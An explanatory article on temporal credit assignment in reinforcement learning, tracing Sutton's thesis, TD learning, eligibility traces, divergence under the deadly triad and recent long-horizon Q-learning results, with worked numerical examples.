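# Temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning: Sutton's thesis, TD learning and eligibility traces

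## The problem of delayed reward

Temporal credit assignment means deciding which earlier moments or decisions deserve credit for a later outcome. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. The reward often comes long after the decisions that earned it. Richard Sutton wrote his 1984 doctoral thesis on this problem. In those years, he and Andrew Barto worked out a solution in which the program learns to predict reward and learns from each change in its prediction.

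Pole balancing shows the difficulty. A pole stands on a cart, attached by a hinge, and at every step the learner applies a force to the cart, which runs along a short track. The attempt fails when the pole tips past a critical angle or the cart hits an end of the track. In the version that Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson studied in 1983, the only training information is a failure signal at that moment, as Barto, Sutton and Watkins explain in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*. Suppose the pole falls after 200 pushes. Push 170 may have caused the fall by leaving the pole swinging too fast to recover, and the thirty pushes after it may all have been the best available. If the learner blames only the last push, it will unlearn a move it should keep. If it blames all 200 equally, most of the pushes it penalizes will be good ones.

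An earlier version of the task did not have this problem. In 1964, Bernard Widrow and Fred Smith had a machine learn to balance a pole from a teacher who could already do it, so the machine had a correct answer to copy for every push. In 1968, Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers removed the teacher and left only the failure signal. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, count this version among the best early examples of a reinforcement learning task. Without a teacher, the learner receives an evaluation of what it did but no information about what it should have done. Barto (1995) points out in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* that this evaluation generally covers the consequences of all the learner's past behaviour at once.

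In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) called this the credit-assignment problem, which is how to distribute credit for a success among the many decisions that went into it. A chess game ends in a win or a loss, but a vast number of internal decisions lie behind the result. If there were a million, each could get a millionth of the credit, but Minsky thought this worked only where the decisions were nearly independent, and such independence made for weak problem solvers. As a warning, he cited a program by Friedberg that tried to write 64-instruction computer programs. It reinforced individual instructions whenever the program containing them succeeded, and on some extremely simple problems it took about a thousand times longer than chance.

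Minsky's main remedy was to break the task into subgoals and reward each one. That works if somebody knows the right subgoals, but the learner may achieve them without achieving the real goal. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, which may find ways to capture them but lose the game. Minsky also sketched a unit that would learn which signals tend to come before reward and issue reinforcement when they appeared. Psychologists knew this effect in animals as secondary reinforcement. Minsky saw a danger here too, since a machine that partly rewards itself may come to value the wrong things. Much of the later work on temporal credit assignment tries to build such a unit and avoid that danger.

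His formulation covers two problems that Sutton (1988) separates in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. Structural credit assignment means deciding which internal parts of a learner should change. In a neural network, these parts are the connection weights, and backpropagation, the standard training method, computes how much each weight contributed to an error in the output. Temporal credit assignment means deciding which outputs in a sequence should change, which is the problem temporal-difference (TD) methods address. For the pole-balancer, finding push 170 is a temporal problem, while finding the weights that produced it is a structural one. A single system can do both with separate mechanisms. By 1986, Anderson had combined backpropagation with a TD method and applied the combination to a nonlinear balancing task.

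### States, rewards and returns

In the textbook's notation, time runs in steps. At step t the learner is in a state, S_t, the situation it faces. For the pole-balancer, the state is the positions and speeds of the cart and pole. The learner chooses an action, A_t, here a push. One step later it receives a reward, R_{t+1}, a number that measures how well things are going, and enters a new state, S_{t+1}. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state, which may involve chance.

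A good policy has to earn reward over the long run, so the learner needs a single number that sums up the future. This is the return, G_t, the discounted sum of all rewards after step t:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. If γ = 0.9 and a three-step episode gives rewards of 2, 0 and 10, the return from the start is 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1. The final reward counts for 8.1 because it comes two steps after the first.

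At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the distant future weighs almost as much as the present. Discounting is used partly to keep the return finite. A task that gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever has an infinite return without discounting, but a return of 10 with γ = 0.9. The choice of γ also changes what counts as good behaviour. Sutton and Barto describe a robot in a maze that receives 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and never learns to escape any faster. Without discounting, the return is 1 however long the robot takes, so it has no incentive to escape sooner. With γ = 0.9, an escape on the tenth step is worth about 0.39 and one on the twentieth about 0.14.

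In pole balancing, the reward can be −1 at failure and 0 otherwise. The return for an attempt is then −0.81 if the pole falls in three steps and about −0.05 if it falls in thirty. Maximising the return therefore means keeping the pole up as long as possible, though the reward includes no measure of angle or balance.

The learner can't know the return in advance because it depends on what happens next, but it can estimate the average. The value of a state, V(s), is the learner's estimate of the expected return from state s under its current policy. Because value depends on the policy, a slightly tilted pole is a safe state for a skilled balancer but a nearly hopeless one for a learner that pushes at random.

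Returns at neighbouring steps are tied together, and the whole approach rests on this. Take γ out of every term after the first:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γ(R_{t+2} + γR_{t+3} + γ²R_{t+4} + …)

The bracket is the return from the next step, so

G_t = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}.

We can now work through the example above backwards. No rewards follow the last step, so G_3 = 0. Then G_2 = 10, G_1 = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and G_0 = 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1, as before.

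The same relation holds on average, so the expected return from a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected return from the state that follows. This is the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who in the 1950s helped develop dynamic programming, a family of methods for solving it. Those methods need a complete model of the task, including the probability of every transition, and the pole-balancer has no such model. But it does make a prediction at each step, and Barto stresses that if γ is below 1, predictions that satisfy the relation at every step must be correct, which is far from obvious. A learner can therefore look for correct predictions by removing the disagreements between neighbouring ones, and it can detect a disagreement after a single step.

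### Waiting for the outcome, or learning on the way

An agent can learn from a delayed outcome in two basic ways. It can wait until the outcome is known and adjust every earlier prediction towards it, or it can adjust each prediction towards the one that follows.

Sutton's 1988 paper gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. The forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A learner that waits for the outcome makes no change until Saturday, then raises the forecast for days like Monday if it rains and lowers it if it stays dry. On Tuesday, a TD learner already raises the forecast for days like Monday, because Tuesday's forecast uses another day's evidence.

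If each correction closes a tenth of the gap, the TD learner moves Monday's figure from 50% to 52.5%. The learner who waits moves it to 55% after a rainy Saturday or 45% after a dry one. If Tuesday's 75% was accurate, it rains three times in four, so the waiting learner's corrected figure also averages 52.5%. Both learners approach the same estimate, but the TD learner does so without the variation caused by chance on individual Saturdays.

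The argument depends on that "if". Had Tuesday's forecast been badly wrong, the TD learner would have copied the mistake into Monday's, whereas Saturday's weather is a fact. Sutton admits that his claim looks counter-intuitive for this reason, because it is hard to see how a later guess could be a better standard than the actual outcome.

Waiting until Saturday also has drawbacks, because the learner must remember each day's observations and predictions and then make all the changes together. In some tasks, the final outcome never arrives. Sutton's example is the total return on shares in a company, which nobody can fully determine unless the company goes out of business.

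In the textbook, methods that learn from actual returns are called Monte Carlo methods. In 1988, Sutton called waiting for the outcome the supervised-learning approach, because it pairs each observation with the final outcome, like a question with its answer. He thought this wasteful because it ignores the order of the observations. In a problem without intermediate steps, learning from the next step is the same as waiting for the outcome. If the forecaster predicted only the next day's weather and got no new information before then, the next thing to learn from would be the outcome itself.

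The successive predictions must also concern the same event. A forecaster who each day predicts the weather exactly a week ahead can't apply the TD method directly, because Monday's forecast is about next Monday and Tuesday's is about next Tuesday. Sutton has the forecaster also predict the weather one to six days ahead, so that each day's weather is forecast on each of the seven days before it.

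In the pole-balancing case, learning during the episode helps assign blame to the right push. Suppose the learner already has reasonably accurate values. If push 170 takes the system from a state with a good predicted return to a state with a poor one, the prediction drops at that step, which provides the missing feedback thirty steps before the pole falls. A beginner has no accurate values yet and must build them from the failure signal while also trying to act on them.

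### From Samuel's checkers to the textbook

Arthur Samuel was the first to implement the idea behind temporal-difference learning, in a 1959 checkers program that adjusted its evaluation of one position using its evaluation of a later one. Minsky discussed the program at length in 1961. After that, according to Sutton and Barto, apparently no one did computational work on temporal-difference learning for about a decade.

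The revival began with Harry Klopf, who proposed in 1972 that excitatory inputs act as rewards for every neuron and inhibitory inputs as punishments, so that the parts of a large system could reinforce one another locally. His idea was further from TD learning than Samuel's program was, but he connected it to trial-and-error learning and to the large experimental literature on animal learning. In 1978 Sutton developed Klopf's ideas into learning rules driven by changes in successive predictions, and he and Barto turned these into a model of classical conditioning, the process by which a dog learns to salivate at a bell. They recognised the connection to Samuel and Minsky only afterwards. In 1981 they also found a 1977 paper by Ian Witten, which appears to be the earliest publication of a TD learning rule.

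Barto, Sutton and Anderson published a system in 1983 with one component that chose actions and another that learned to evaluate them, now known as the actor and the critic. In his thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton (1984) studied how a learner can credit the right earlier decisions when reward comes late. Barto, Sutton and Watkins describe the thesis as a systematic exploration of the 1983 system, whose critic had to learn from a rare failure signal how to judge each decision as it was made.

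Until Sutton's 1988 paper, TD methods had always been parts of larger systems, and nobody had a theory of why they performed well. To prove results about them, Sutton left out the choice of actions and studied TD learning as a way to predict any event, such as rain. This gave him the first formal results on when such predictions are correct.

Sutton and Barto gathered this work into their 1998 textbook. In the second edition, published in 2018, they write that all the methods in the book are, in a sense, directed at the credit assignment problem, which Minsky named. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes linking actions to their long-term consequences as a longstanding challenge for the field.

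## Learning from the next prediction

The simplest TD method, TD(0), changes one value at each step. It follows from the relation G_t = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}. A Monte Carlo method moves the value of a state part of the way towards the actual return:

V(S_t) ← V(S_t) + α[G_t − V(S_t)]

The step size, α, is the fraction of the error that one update corrects. After a single step the learner knows R_{t+1} but not G_{t+1}, so TD(0) uses the current estimate, V(S_{t+1}), in its place:

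V(S_t) ← V(S_t) + α[R_{t+1} + γV(S_{t+1}) − V(S_t)]

The term in brackets is the TD error, δ_t, so the rule shortens to V(S_t) ← V(S_t) + αδ_t. A final state has a value of 0 because no reward follows it. Updating an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate is called bootstrapping.

The textbook illustrates the rule with a drive home from the office. The driver predicts how many minutes remain, without discounting, so the reward for each leg is the time it takes.

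| Moment | Predicted minutes to go | Minutes until the next moment | TD error | Monte Carlo error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 30 | 5 | +10 | +13 |
| Reaching the car, in rain | 35 | 15 | −5 | +3 |
| Leaving the highway | 15 | 10 | +5 | +8 |
| Stuck behind a truck | 10 | 10 | +3 | +3 |
| Entering the home street | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods' updates differ most for the prediction made at the car. The highway drive was faster than predicted, so TD(0) lowers the prediction for setting out in rain. The Monte Carlo method raises it because a slow truck later made the trip longer, although the truck had nothing to do with the rain. Each Monte Carlo error is the sum of the TD errors from that row down (13 = 10 − 5 + 5 + 3 + 0), provided the predictions stay fixed during the drive.

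### When a guess is the better target

Sutton uses an example from a game to defend learning from the later prediction. A player knows one position well and has lost 90% of the games that went through it. In a new game, the player reaches a position never seen before, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the bad position has a value of 0.1. If the new position starts at 0.5 and α = 0.1, a Monte Carlo method raises its value to 0.55, because the only game through it ended in a win. TD(0) lowers it to 0.46, because it led to a position that usually loses.

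TD(0) gives the more sensible answer here because the 0.1 sums up many games, while the win is a single lucky result. If the player had lost, as happens nine times in ten, the Monte Carlo method would have moved the new position's value towards 0, which is too low. TD(0) would have made the same change as before.

As with the weather forecasts, this works only if the later prediction is accurate, and Sutton admits that the example can't prove that TD methods do better on balance. He also describes a case where they can fail. Suppose the bad position usually leads to a loss, but always leads to a win when the player reaches it from the new position. Its low value is then about right on average, but wrong for games that pass through the new position. A Monte Carlo method learns from the wins that the new position is good, while TD(0) keeps moving the new position's value towards the bad position's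 low value.

The bad position, as the learner sees it, leaves out some history that affects the result. A picture of a chessboard has the same defect, since it doesn't show whether the king has already moved and so lost the right to castle. A process has the Markov property if its present state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. TD(0) depends on this property much more than Monte Carlo methods do.

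Bootstrapping also needs to be tied to actual outcomes, because predictions can all agree with one another and still be wrong. Samuel's checkers program matched each evaluation to a later one, but, as Sutton explains, nothing tied the evaluation of the final position to the result of the game. Giving every position the same score therefore satisfied the learning rule perfectly. Samuel was aware of this and added a fixed term for the program's advantage in pieces, but the adjustable terms could still cancel it.

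Samuel's program sometimes got worse during long runs of self-play. He found that resetting its largest weight to zero made it improve again, and thought this had moved the program out of a local optimum, a setting that no small change improves. Sutton suggests that the program had instead drifted into evaluations that barely changed during a game and had little to do with winning. TD(0) avoids this because its target at the last step is the actual result. If every position has a value of 0.5, the error is +0.5 for the last position before a win and −0.5 for the last before a loss. Learning moves these two values apart, and the values of earlier positions then follow.

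### The random walk

Sutton proposed that TD methods gain an advantage whenever the learner can observe a state that changes over time. He tested this on one of the simplest such systems, a random walk over five states in a row. Each walk starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability until it steps off one end. The outcome is 1 if it finishes on the right and 0 if it finishes on the left, so the value of a state is the probability of finishing on the right from there. Each state's true value is the average of its two neighbours' values, with 0 beyond the left end and 1 beyond the right, so the five values are evenly spaced at 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6.

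He generated 100 training sets of ten walks and gave the same sets to seven methods that differed only in a parameter, λ. At λ = 0 the method is TD(0), at λ = 1 it makes the same changes as a Monte Carlo method, and the five settings in between blend the two. In the first experiment, each method went through the ten walks in a set repeatedly, added up the changes from all ten before applying them, and stopped when the values no longer moved. The experiment therefore compares the final values each method reaches from the same limited data, regardless of how fast it learns.

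Sutton measured the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the final values and the true ones. The error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1. The journal later printed a corrected graph of these results in an *Erratum*. The corrected graph's error axis runs from 0.19 to 0.25, so the gap between the best and worst settings is at most about 0.06. That gap is small compared with the total error of about 0.2, but well above the standard error of about 0.01. When Sutton presented each training set only once, the best λ was about 0.3.

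The result is surprising because the Monte Carlo method, when trained repeatedly on the same ten walks, finds the values with the smallest possible squared error on their observed outcomes. But Sutton measured the error against the true probabilities, and values that closely fit ten walks also fit the chance variation in them.

### What TD(0) converges to

Sutton also proved two theorems about TD(0) for Markov processes in which every sequence eventually ends, with each state's value computed as a weighted sum of the numbers that describe it. These descriptions must be linearly independent, which means the weights can be set to give the states any combination of values. The simplest case is a table with one entry per state.

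The first theorem concerns a learner that keeps seeing new sequences and updates its weights after each one. If the step size α is small enough, the learner's expected predictions converge to the true expected outcomes from any starting weights. With a fixed α, the predictions themselves keep varying with the latest sequences, but later proofs showed that they converge with probability 1 if α shrinks on a suitable schedule. Sutton left convergence for λ between 0 and 1 as a conjecture.

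The proof is easiest to follow for a table. Let V be the list of values, and Q the matrix of probabilities of moving from one non-final state to another. Let h be the list of each state's expected outcome from ending on the next step, counting 0 if the sequence continues. The true values, V*, satisfy V* = h + QV*. If D is a diagonal matrix of the average number of visits to each state in a sequence, the average effect of one sequence is

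V ← V + αD(h + QV − V).

Subtracting V* from both sides shows that each sequence multiplies the average error, V − V*, by the matrix I − αD(I − Q), where I is the identity matrix. Sutton shows that D(I − Q) is positive definite, so repeated multiplication shrinks the error to zero when α is small. His argument relies on the visits counted in D coming from the same process that produces the transitions in Q, so states must be updated as often as that process visits them.

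The second theorem helps explain the random-walk result. If the learner repeatedly goes through a finite training set and applies its changes after each full pass, TD(0) converges to the maximum-likelihood predictions, again for small enough α. A maximum-likelihood estimate is the one that makes the observed data most probable. After seven heads in ten tosses, for example, the estimated chance of heads is 0.7. Here, the maximum-likelihood predictions are the values calculated by treating the observed frequency of each transition as its true probability. For n states, calculating them directly can take memory of order n² and computation of order n³, whereas TD(0) approaches the same answer with memory of order n.

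The textbook shows the difference with eight episodes. One starts in state A, moves to state B with a reward of 0, and ends with another reward of 0. The other seven start in B and end immediately, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. There is no discounting. Both methods set V(B) to 3/4, because six of the eight visits to B earned 1. For A, the Monte Carlo method gives V(A) = 0, the only return observed from A. TD(0) gives V(A) = 0 + V(B) = 3/4, because A led to B on its only visit.

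The Monte Carlo answer fits the episode from A exactly. If the process is Markov, however, the TD answer should predict new episodes better, because it uses all eight visits to B instead of one. If arriving from A changes what happens in B, as in Sutton's odd game, the Monte Carlo answer of 0 may be closer to the truth, but one visit to A is not enough to tell which case holds.

### The deadly triad

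Most large tasks have far too many states for a table, so the learner computes values from shared adjustable weights, a method called function approximation. Adjusting the weights for one state also changes the values of others. With bootstrapping, an update can therefore move its own target, because the target includes the estimated value of the next state.

Suppose the values of two states depend on a single weight, w. The first state has a value of w, the second has a value of 2w, and the first always leads to the second with a reward of 0. If γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and w = 10, the first state has a value of 10 and a target of 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the TD error is 8 and the update raises w to 10.8. This also raises the second state's value to 21.6, which moves the target to 19.44 and increases the error to 8.64. Each update from the first state multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1) = 1.08, so 100 of them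 make w about 2,200 times larger, even though the reward is always 0. This growth occurs whenever γ is above 0.5, and a smaller step size only slows it.

For this to happen, the learner must keep updating the w state without updating the 2w state. A learner that evaluates the policy it is following can't do that, because it also has to leave the 2w state, and it updates that state when it does. Suppose the episode ends on leaving the 2w state, with a reward of 0. The TD error is −2w, and the state's value changes by 2 for each unit of w, so the update to w is 0.1 × (−2w) × 2 = −0.4w. Together the two updates multiply w by 1.08 × 0.6, or about 0.65, so w shrinks towards its correct value of 0.

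The correction can be missing in off-policy learning, where a learner evaluates one policy using data from another. In the 2w state, the policy that collected the data may always take an action that the evaluated policy would never take. Those steps carry no information about the evaluated policy, so the learner gives them zero weight.

The textbook calls the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy training the "deadly triad". Removing any one of them prevents the divergence in this example. Training on the evaluated policy's own behaviour makes w shrink, as above. With a table instead of function approximation, the value of the w state would rise to 0.9 times that of the 2w state and stop there. A Monte Carlo method, which doesn't bootstrap, would use the actual return of 0 as its target and multiply w by 0.9 at each update.

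These two states are only a fragment of a task, but Leemon Baird published a complete example in 1995. It has seven states, eight weights and no rewards, so setting every weight to zero gives exactly the right values. The state descriptions are linearly independent, as in Sutton's theorems. Yet off-policy TD(0) drives the weights to infinity at any positive step size, because the states don't receive updates in the proportions that the evaluated policy would produce. The weights also diverge when every state receives its average update at once, so chance is not the cause.

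Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning are all hard to give up. Large tasks need function approximation. Without bootstrapping, a learner has to wait for the outcome before updating its predictions, and it often learns more slowly. Off-policy learning lets a robot learn from recordings of other robots or of its own earlier behaviour.

### Errors over long chains

Even when the weights don't diverge, small errors can add up. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a sum like the one in the driving example. On a fixed chain of states with a known final value and no discounting, the error in any prediction equals the sum of the one-step mismatches from there to the end. If 1,000 steps each have a mismatch of 0.01 in the same direction, the first prediction is wrong by 10. If the mismatches are random and unrelated, they partly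 cancel, and the typical error is 0.01 × √1000, or about 0.3. The training error measures only the mismatch at each step, so it can be small while the early predictions are poor.

Discounting limits the build-up to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The learner can also bootstrap less often by adding up the rewards from h recorded steps before it uses an estimate. According to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026), treating h actions as one decision in this way reduces the factor from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γ^h), or from 100 to about 10 when h = 10.

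In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated combination lock. The lock has between 256 and 4,096 states in a row, and each state has one correct action out of two. The correct action moves the learner forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the learner reaches the goal. The learner used Q-learning, an off-policy TD method that estimates a value for each action in each state and bootstraps from the best action in the next state. A neural network computed the values. One version bootstrapped after every step and another after 64 steps. Both had the same correct values to learn, and the researchers trained each version on two datasets and kept its better result.

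As the lock grew longer, the one-step version's performance fell faster than the 64-step version's. The two had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's value estimates were much further from the true values and became less accurate with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

Xu and colleagues ran a modified version of the test with a million updates at each length. Between 512 and 4,096 states, the one-step method's value error grew by three orders of magnitude. The individual mismatches must have grown, because eight times as many mismatches of the same size could make the total at most eight times larger. One plausible reason is that a one-step update moves information about the goal back by only one state, so a million updates accomplish less on a longer lock.

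More data didn't solve the problem on harder tasks. Park and colleagues trained standard methods on four simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount, but success rates often levelled off far below 100%. Bootstrapping over several steps substantially improved results on many of the tasks, with networks of the same size.

In off-policy learning, however, longer steps can lead the learner to undervalue an action, because the recorded actions that follow it may be poor ones that the learner's policy would avoid. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) measured both problems in a maze that takes a simulated humanoid robot thousands of steps to cross. One-step learning never succeeded. The success rate was 38.4% when the learner bootstrapped after four steps, but only 6.1% when it bootstrapped after 64.

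Every reward in the maze was −1 or 0, so no correct value could be above zero. In 14 of the 15 one-step runs, the average value rose above zero and kept growing, to more than 900 in some cases. Abraham and colleagues kept the one-step updates but added a penalty for values inconsistent with the rewards along recorded stretches of up to 64 steps. The values then stayed within the possible range, and success rose to 75.7%.

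## Eligibility traces and TD(λ)

TD(0) is slow to spread information about a reward, because each update changes only the value of the state the learner has just left. Suppose a corridor has 50 states, the only reward comes at the far end, and every value starts at 0. The first trip changes only the last state's value. The second trip changes the last two, and the first state's value stays at 0 until the fiftieth trip. An eligibility trace speeds this up by keeping a fading record of recent states. The record sets how much each state's value changes when a TD error occurs, so a single error can correct many earlier predictions.

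The idea comes from Harry Klopf's 1972 theory of the neuron. Klopf proposed that when a neuron fires, the synapses that helped it fire become "eligible" for change. They then grow stronger if reward follows soon enough, or weaker if punishment does. Sutton and Barto may have been the first to use the term "eligibility trace", in 1981. They also describe later experiments that are consistent with Klopf's proposal, in which certain synapses in the brain changed lastingly only if a pulse of dopamine arrived within a window of up to ten seconds after they were active.

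### From Monte Carlo to TD(λ)

Sutton reached traces in 1988 by rearranging the Monte Carlo rule. Take an episode without discounting whose only reward is the final outcome, G, and let S_{T−1} be the last state before the end. As in the driving example, the Monte Carlo error for any state is then a sum of changes in prediction:

G − V(S_t) = [V(S_{t+1}) − V(S_t)] + [V(S_{t+2}) − V(S_{t+1})] + … + [G − V(S_{T−1})]

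Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Each bracket is the TD error of one step, which gives

G − V(S_t) = δ_t + δ_{t+1} + … + δ_{T−1}.

Suppose an episode passes through three states, D, E and F. The Monte Carlo rule changes D's value by α(δ_0 + δ_1 + δ_2), E's by α(δ_1 + δ_2) and F's by αδ_2. A Monte Carlo learner computes these changes state by state after the episode ends. A learner can get the same totals by applying each error as soon as it arrives, first δ_0 to D, then δ_1 to D and E, then δ_2 to all three. This requires only a running record of the states visited so far, rather than the whole sequence.

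Sutton called this method TD(1). The first theorem in his paper is that when predictions are weighted sums, TD(1) makes the same total change to the weights over a sequence as the Widrow-Hoff rule, a standard supervised-learning method. The regrouping above proves this, assuming that the weights stay fixed until the sequence ends. For sequences of up to M steps, he estimated that TD(1) often needs only 1/M of the memory and computing speed that the Widrow-Hoff rule needs, because it spreads the arithmetic over the whole sequence.

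TD(1) applies each new error in full to every earlier state. The general method, TD(λ), applies less of it to states further back. A state visited k steps ago gets a share of λ^k, or (γλ)^k with discounting, since a reward k steps later is worth γ^k as much. The learner can keep track of these shares without a list of past visits. Each state s has a trace, e(s), which starts the episode at 0, and every step brings three updates:

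e(s) ← γλe(s), for every state s

e(S_t) ← e(S_t) + 1

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ_t e(s), for every state s

Sutton pointed out that credit could fade in other patterns, but this one has the advantage that the new trace depends only on the old trace and the current state. With function approximation, the learner keeps one trace for each weight. Instead of adding 1 to the trace, it adds the gradient, which measures how much V(S_t) would change for a small change in that weight.

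The random walk from the previous section shows the effect of λ. Suppose a walk starts in the middle state, D, moves right through E and F, and ends with an outcome of 1. All values start at 0.5, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1. The first two TD errors are 0 because neighbouring values are equal, and the third is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If λ = 0.5, the traces at that moment are 1 for F, 0.5 for E and 0.25 for D, so E's value rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025.

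| State | True value | After the walk, λ = 0 | After the walk, λ = 0.5 | After the walk, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5125 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.55 |
| F | 0.833 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

TD(0) does not change E's value, although it is too low. TD(1) corrects E's value the most, but it raises D's value just as much, and D's value was already correct. Half of all walks from D end on the left, and this one ended on the right by chance.

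### Learning from a single pass

On the random walk, λ = 0 did best when Sutton trained each method repeatedly on the same ten walks, but a λ of about 0.3 did best when he trained each method on them only once. In the single-pass experiment, all values started at 0.5, and each method updated them after every walk. Sutton tried a range of step sizes and compared the methods using the best one for each.

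TD(1) was again the worst, whatever the step size. Sutton attributed the poorer performance of λ = 0 to how slowly it spreads information. Repeated passes make up for this because each one carries a change back by another state, but here the learner saw each of the ten walks only once.

He also suggested working backwards through a finished walk. The learner first moves F's value towards the outcome, then E's towards F's new value, then D's towards E's. In the example above, the values become 0.55, 0.505 and 0.5005, so the outcome affects D after one pass even without a trace. But the learner must store the walk and wait for it to end. Sutton thought this approach should give the best predictions when the data are already in a database.

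Later results also favour intermediate values of λ. In the textbook's comparison on four tasks, which includes unpublished pole-balancing data from Sutton's 1984 study, an intermediate λ generally did best on all four. Sutton and Barto say that performance drops sharply as a method gets close to pure Monte Carlo, but they have no good theory of which λ to choose. They recommend traces when data are scarce or rewards are long delayed. If a fast simulator can produce unlimited data, the extra computation traces require often isn't worth it, and one-step methods do better.

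### The forward and backward views

The textbook also explains λ in terms of the target of each update. A learner can add up n actual rewards before it bootstraps, which gives the n-step return:

G_{t:t+n} = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + … + γ^{n−1}R_{t+n} + γ^n V(S_{t+n})

The λ-return is a weighted average of the n-step returns for every n:

G_t^λ = (1 − λ)(G_{t:t+1} + λG_{t:t+2} + λ²G_{t:t+3} + …)

With λ = 0.5, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Once n extends past the end of the episode, the n-step return is the actual return, so the actual return gets all the remaining weight.

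For state D in the example, the one-step return is E's value of 0.5, with a weight of 0.5. The two-step return is F's value of 0.5, with a weight of 0.25. The outcome of 1 has the remaining weight of 0.25. The λ-return is therefore 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.625. Moving D's value a tenth of the way from 0.5 to 0.625 gives 0.5125, the same value that the trace produced.

Sutton and Barto call this the forward view, because the learner updates each state by looking ahead to later rewards and states. The disadvantage is that the learner has to wait for them. Traces are the backward view, in which the learner applies each new error to states it has already visited. The two views produce exactly the same total change over an episode if the values stay fixed until it ends. This is because the difference between the λ-return and V(S_t) equals δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, which the learner can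 regroup by error, as in TD(1).

Most learners update their values at every step, so TD(λ) matches the forward view only approximately. On a random walk with 19 states, the two performed almost identically at step sizes up to the best one, but TD(λ) did much worse at larger step sizes.

Another problem with updating during an episode is that two successive predictions can differ just because the weights changed between them. Sutton warned that this could make learning unstable in extreme cases, and proposed computing both predictions with the same weights. The critic in his 1984 thesis did this, but the one in the 1983 pole-balancing system did not.

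In 2014, Harm van Seijen and Sutton made the forward and backward views agree exactly during an episode, provided the predictions are weighted sums of features. Their ideal was a learner that, after every step, redoes all the episode's updates with the newest data. Their algorithm, true online TD(λ), reaches the same weights without redoing any updates. It needs no more memory than TD(λ) but about 50% more computation per step.

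True online TD(λ) uses a different kind of trace, and the difference appears when the learner returns to a state before its trace has faded. Suppose the trace is down to 0.8:

- An accumulating trace, the kind described so far, adds 1 and becomes 1.8.
- A replacing trace goes back to 1.
- A dutch trace, which true online TD(λ) uses, adds 1 minus α times the faded trace. With α = 0.1 it becomes 1.72.

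Accumulating traces can grow large. If the learner stays in one state for many steps with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the trace approaches 1/(1 − γλ), or about 17. At α = 0.1, one TD error would then change the state's value by 1.7 times the error, which overshoots the target. Sutton and Barto regard replacing traces as a crude approximation to dutch traces, which usually perform better. But dutch traces aren't available for neural networks, so accumulating traces are still used there.

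### Convergence and accuracy

In 1992, Peter Dayan proved Sutton's conjecture that the expected predictions converge for every λ between 0 and 1. When the values are stored in a table, the predictions approach the true values whichever λ is used, so λ affects only how quickly and smoothly they converge.

With function approximation, λ also affects the final answer. The weights may be unable to represent the true values exactly, and bootstrapping can then settle on something worse than the best available fit. In 1997 John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy put a limit on the damage for predictions that are weighted sums, when the learner evaluates the policy it is following. In the textbook's version, the mean squared error that TD(λ) reaches in the long run is at most

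(1 − γλ)/(1 − γ)

times the smallest error that any weights could achieve. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 100 for λ = 0, about 6 for λ = 0.95, and 1 for λ = 1.

The bound is lowest at λ = 1, even though λ = 1 performed poorly in the experiments. The bound describes the worst case after unlimited experience, so it doesn't reflect the chance variation in limited experience, which is the main weakness of a Monte Carlo method like TD(1).

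### Recency and causation

Eligibility traces assign credit by recency, and the credit fades quickly. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a trace loses about 6% at each step. After 100 steps it has fallen to about 0.002 of its initial value, so an error then has almost no effect on the value estimate of the state visited 100 steps earlier.

In the earlier example, the pole falls after 200 pushes because of push 170. By the time it falls, the trace of the state before that push has faded to about 0.16, so the final state gets about six times as much blame. Credit assignment improves once the values are fairly accurate, because the prediction then drops at push 170, while the trace is still fresh. TD(λ) therefore still depends on bootstrapping over long delays.

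Klopf had imagined a trace that would peak at the typical delay between a neuron's activity and its consequences, so the most recent event wouldn't automatically get the most credit. Sutton and Barto describe their own steadily fading traces as placeholders for something closer to Klopf's, which they think would assign credit more precisely.

Whatever its shape, a trace like this records only when something happened, so every recently visited state gets credit for a good result, including states that had nothing to do with it. This makes learning noisier but does little harm when the aim is prediction, because a state's value only has to forecast the return, and coincidences average out over many episodes.

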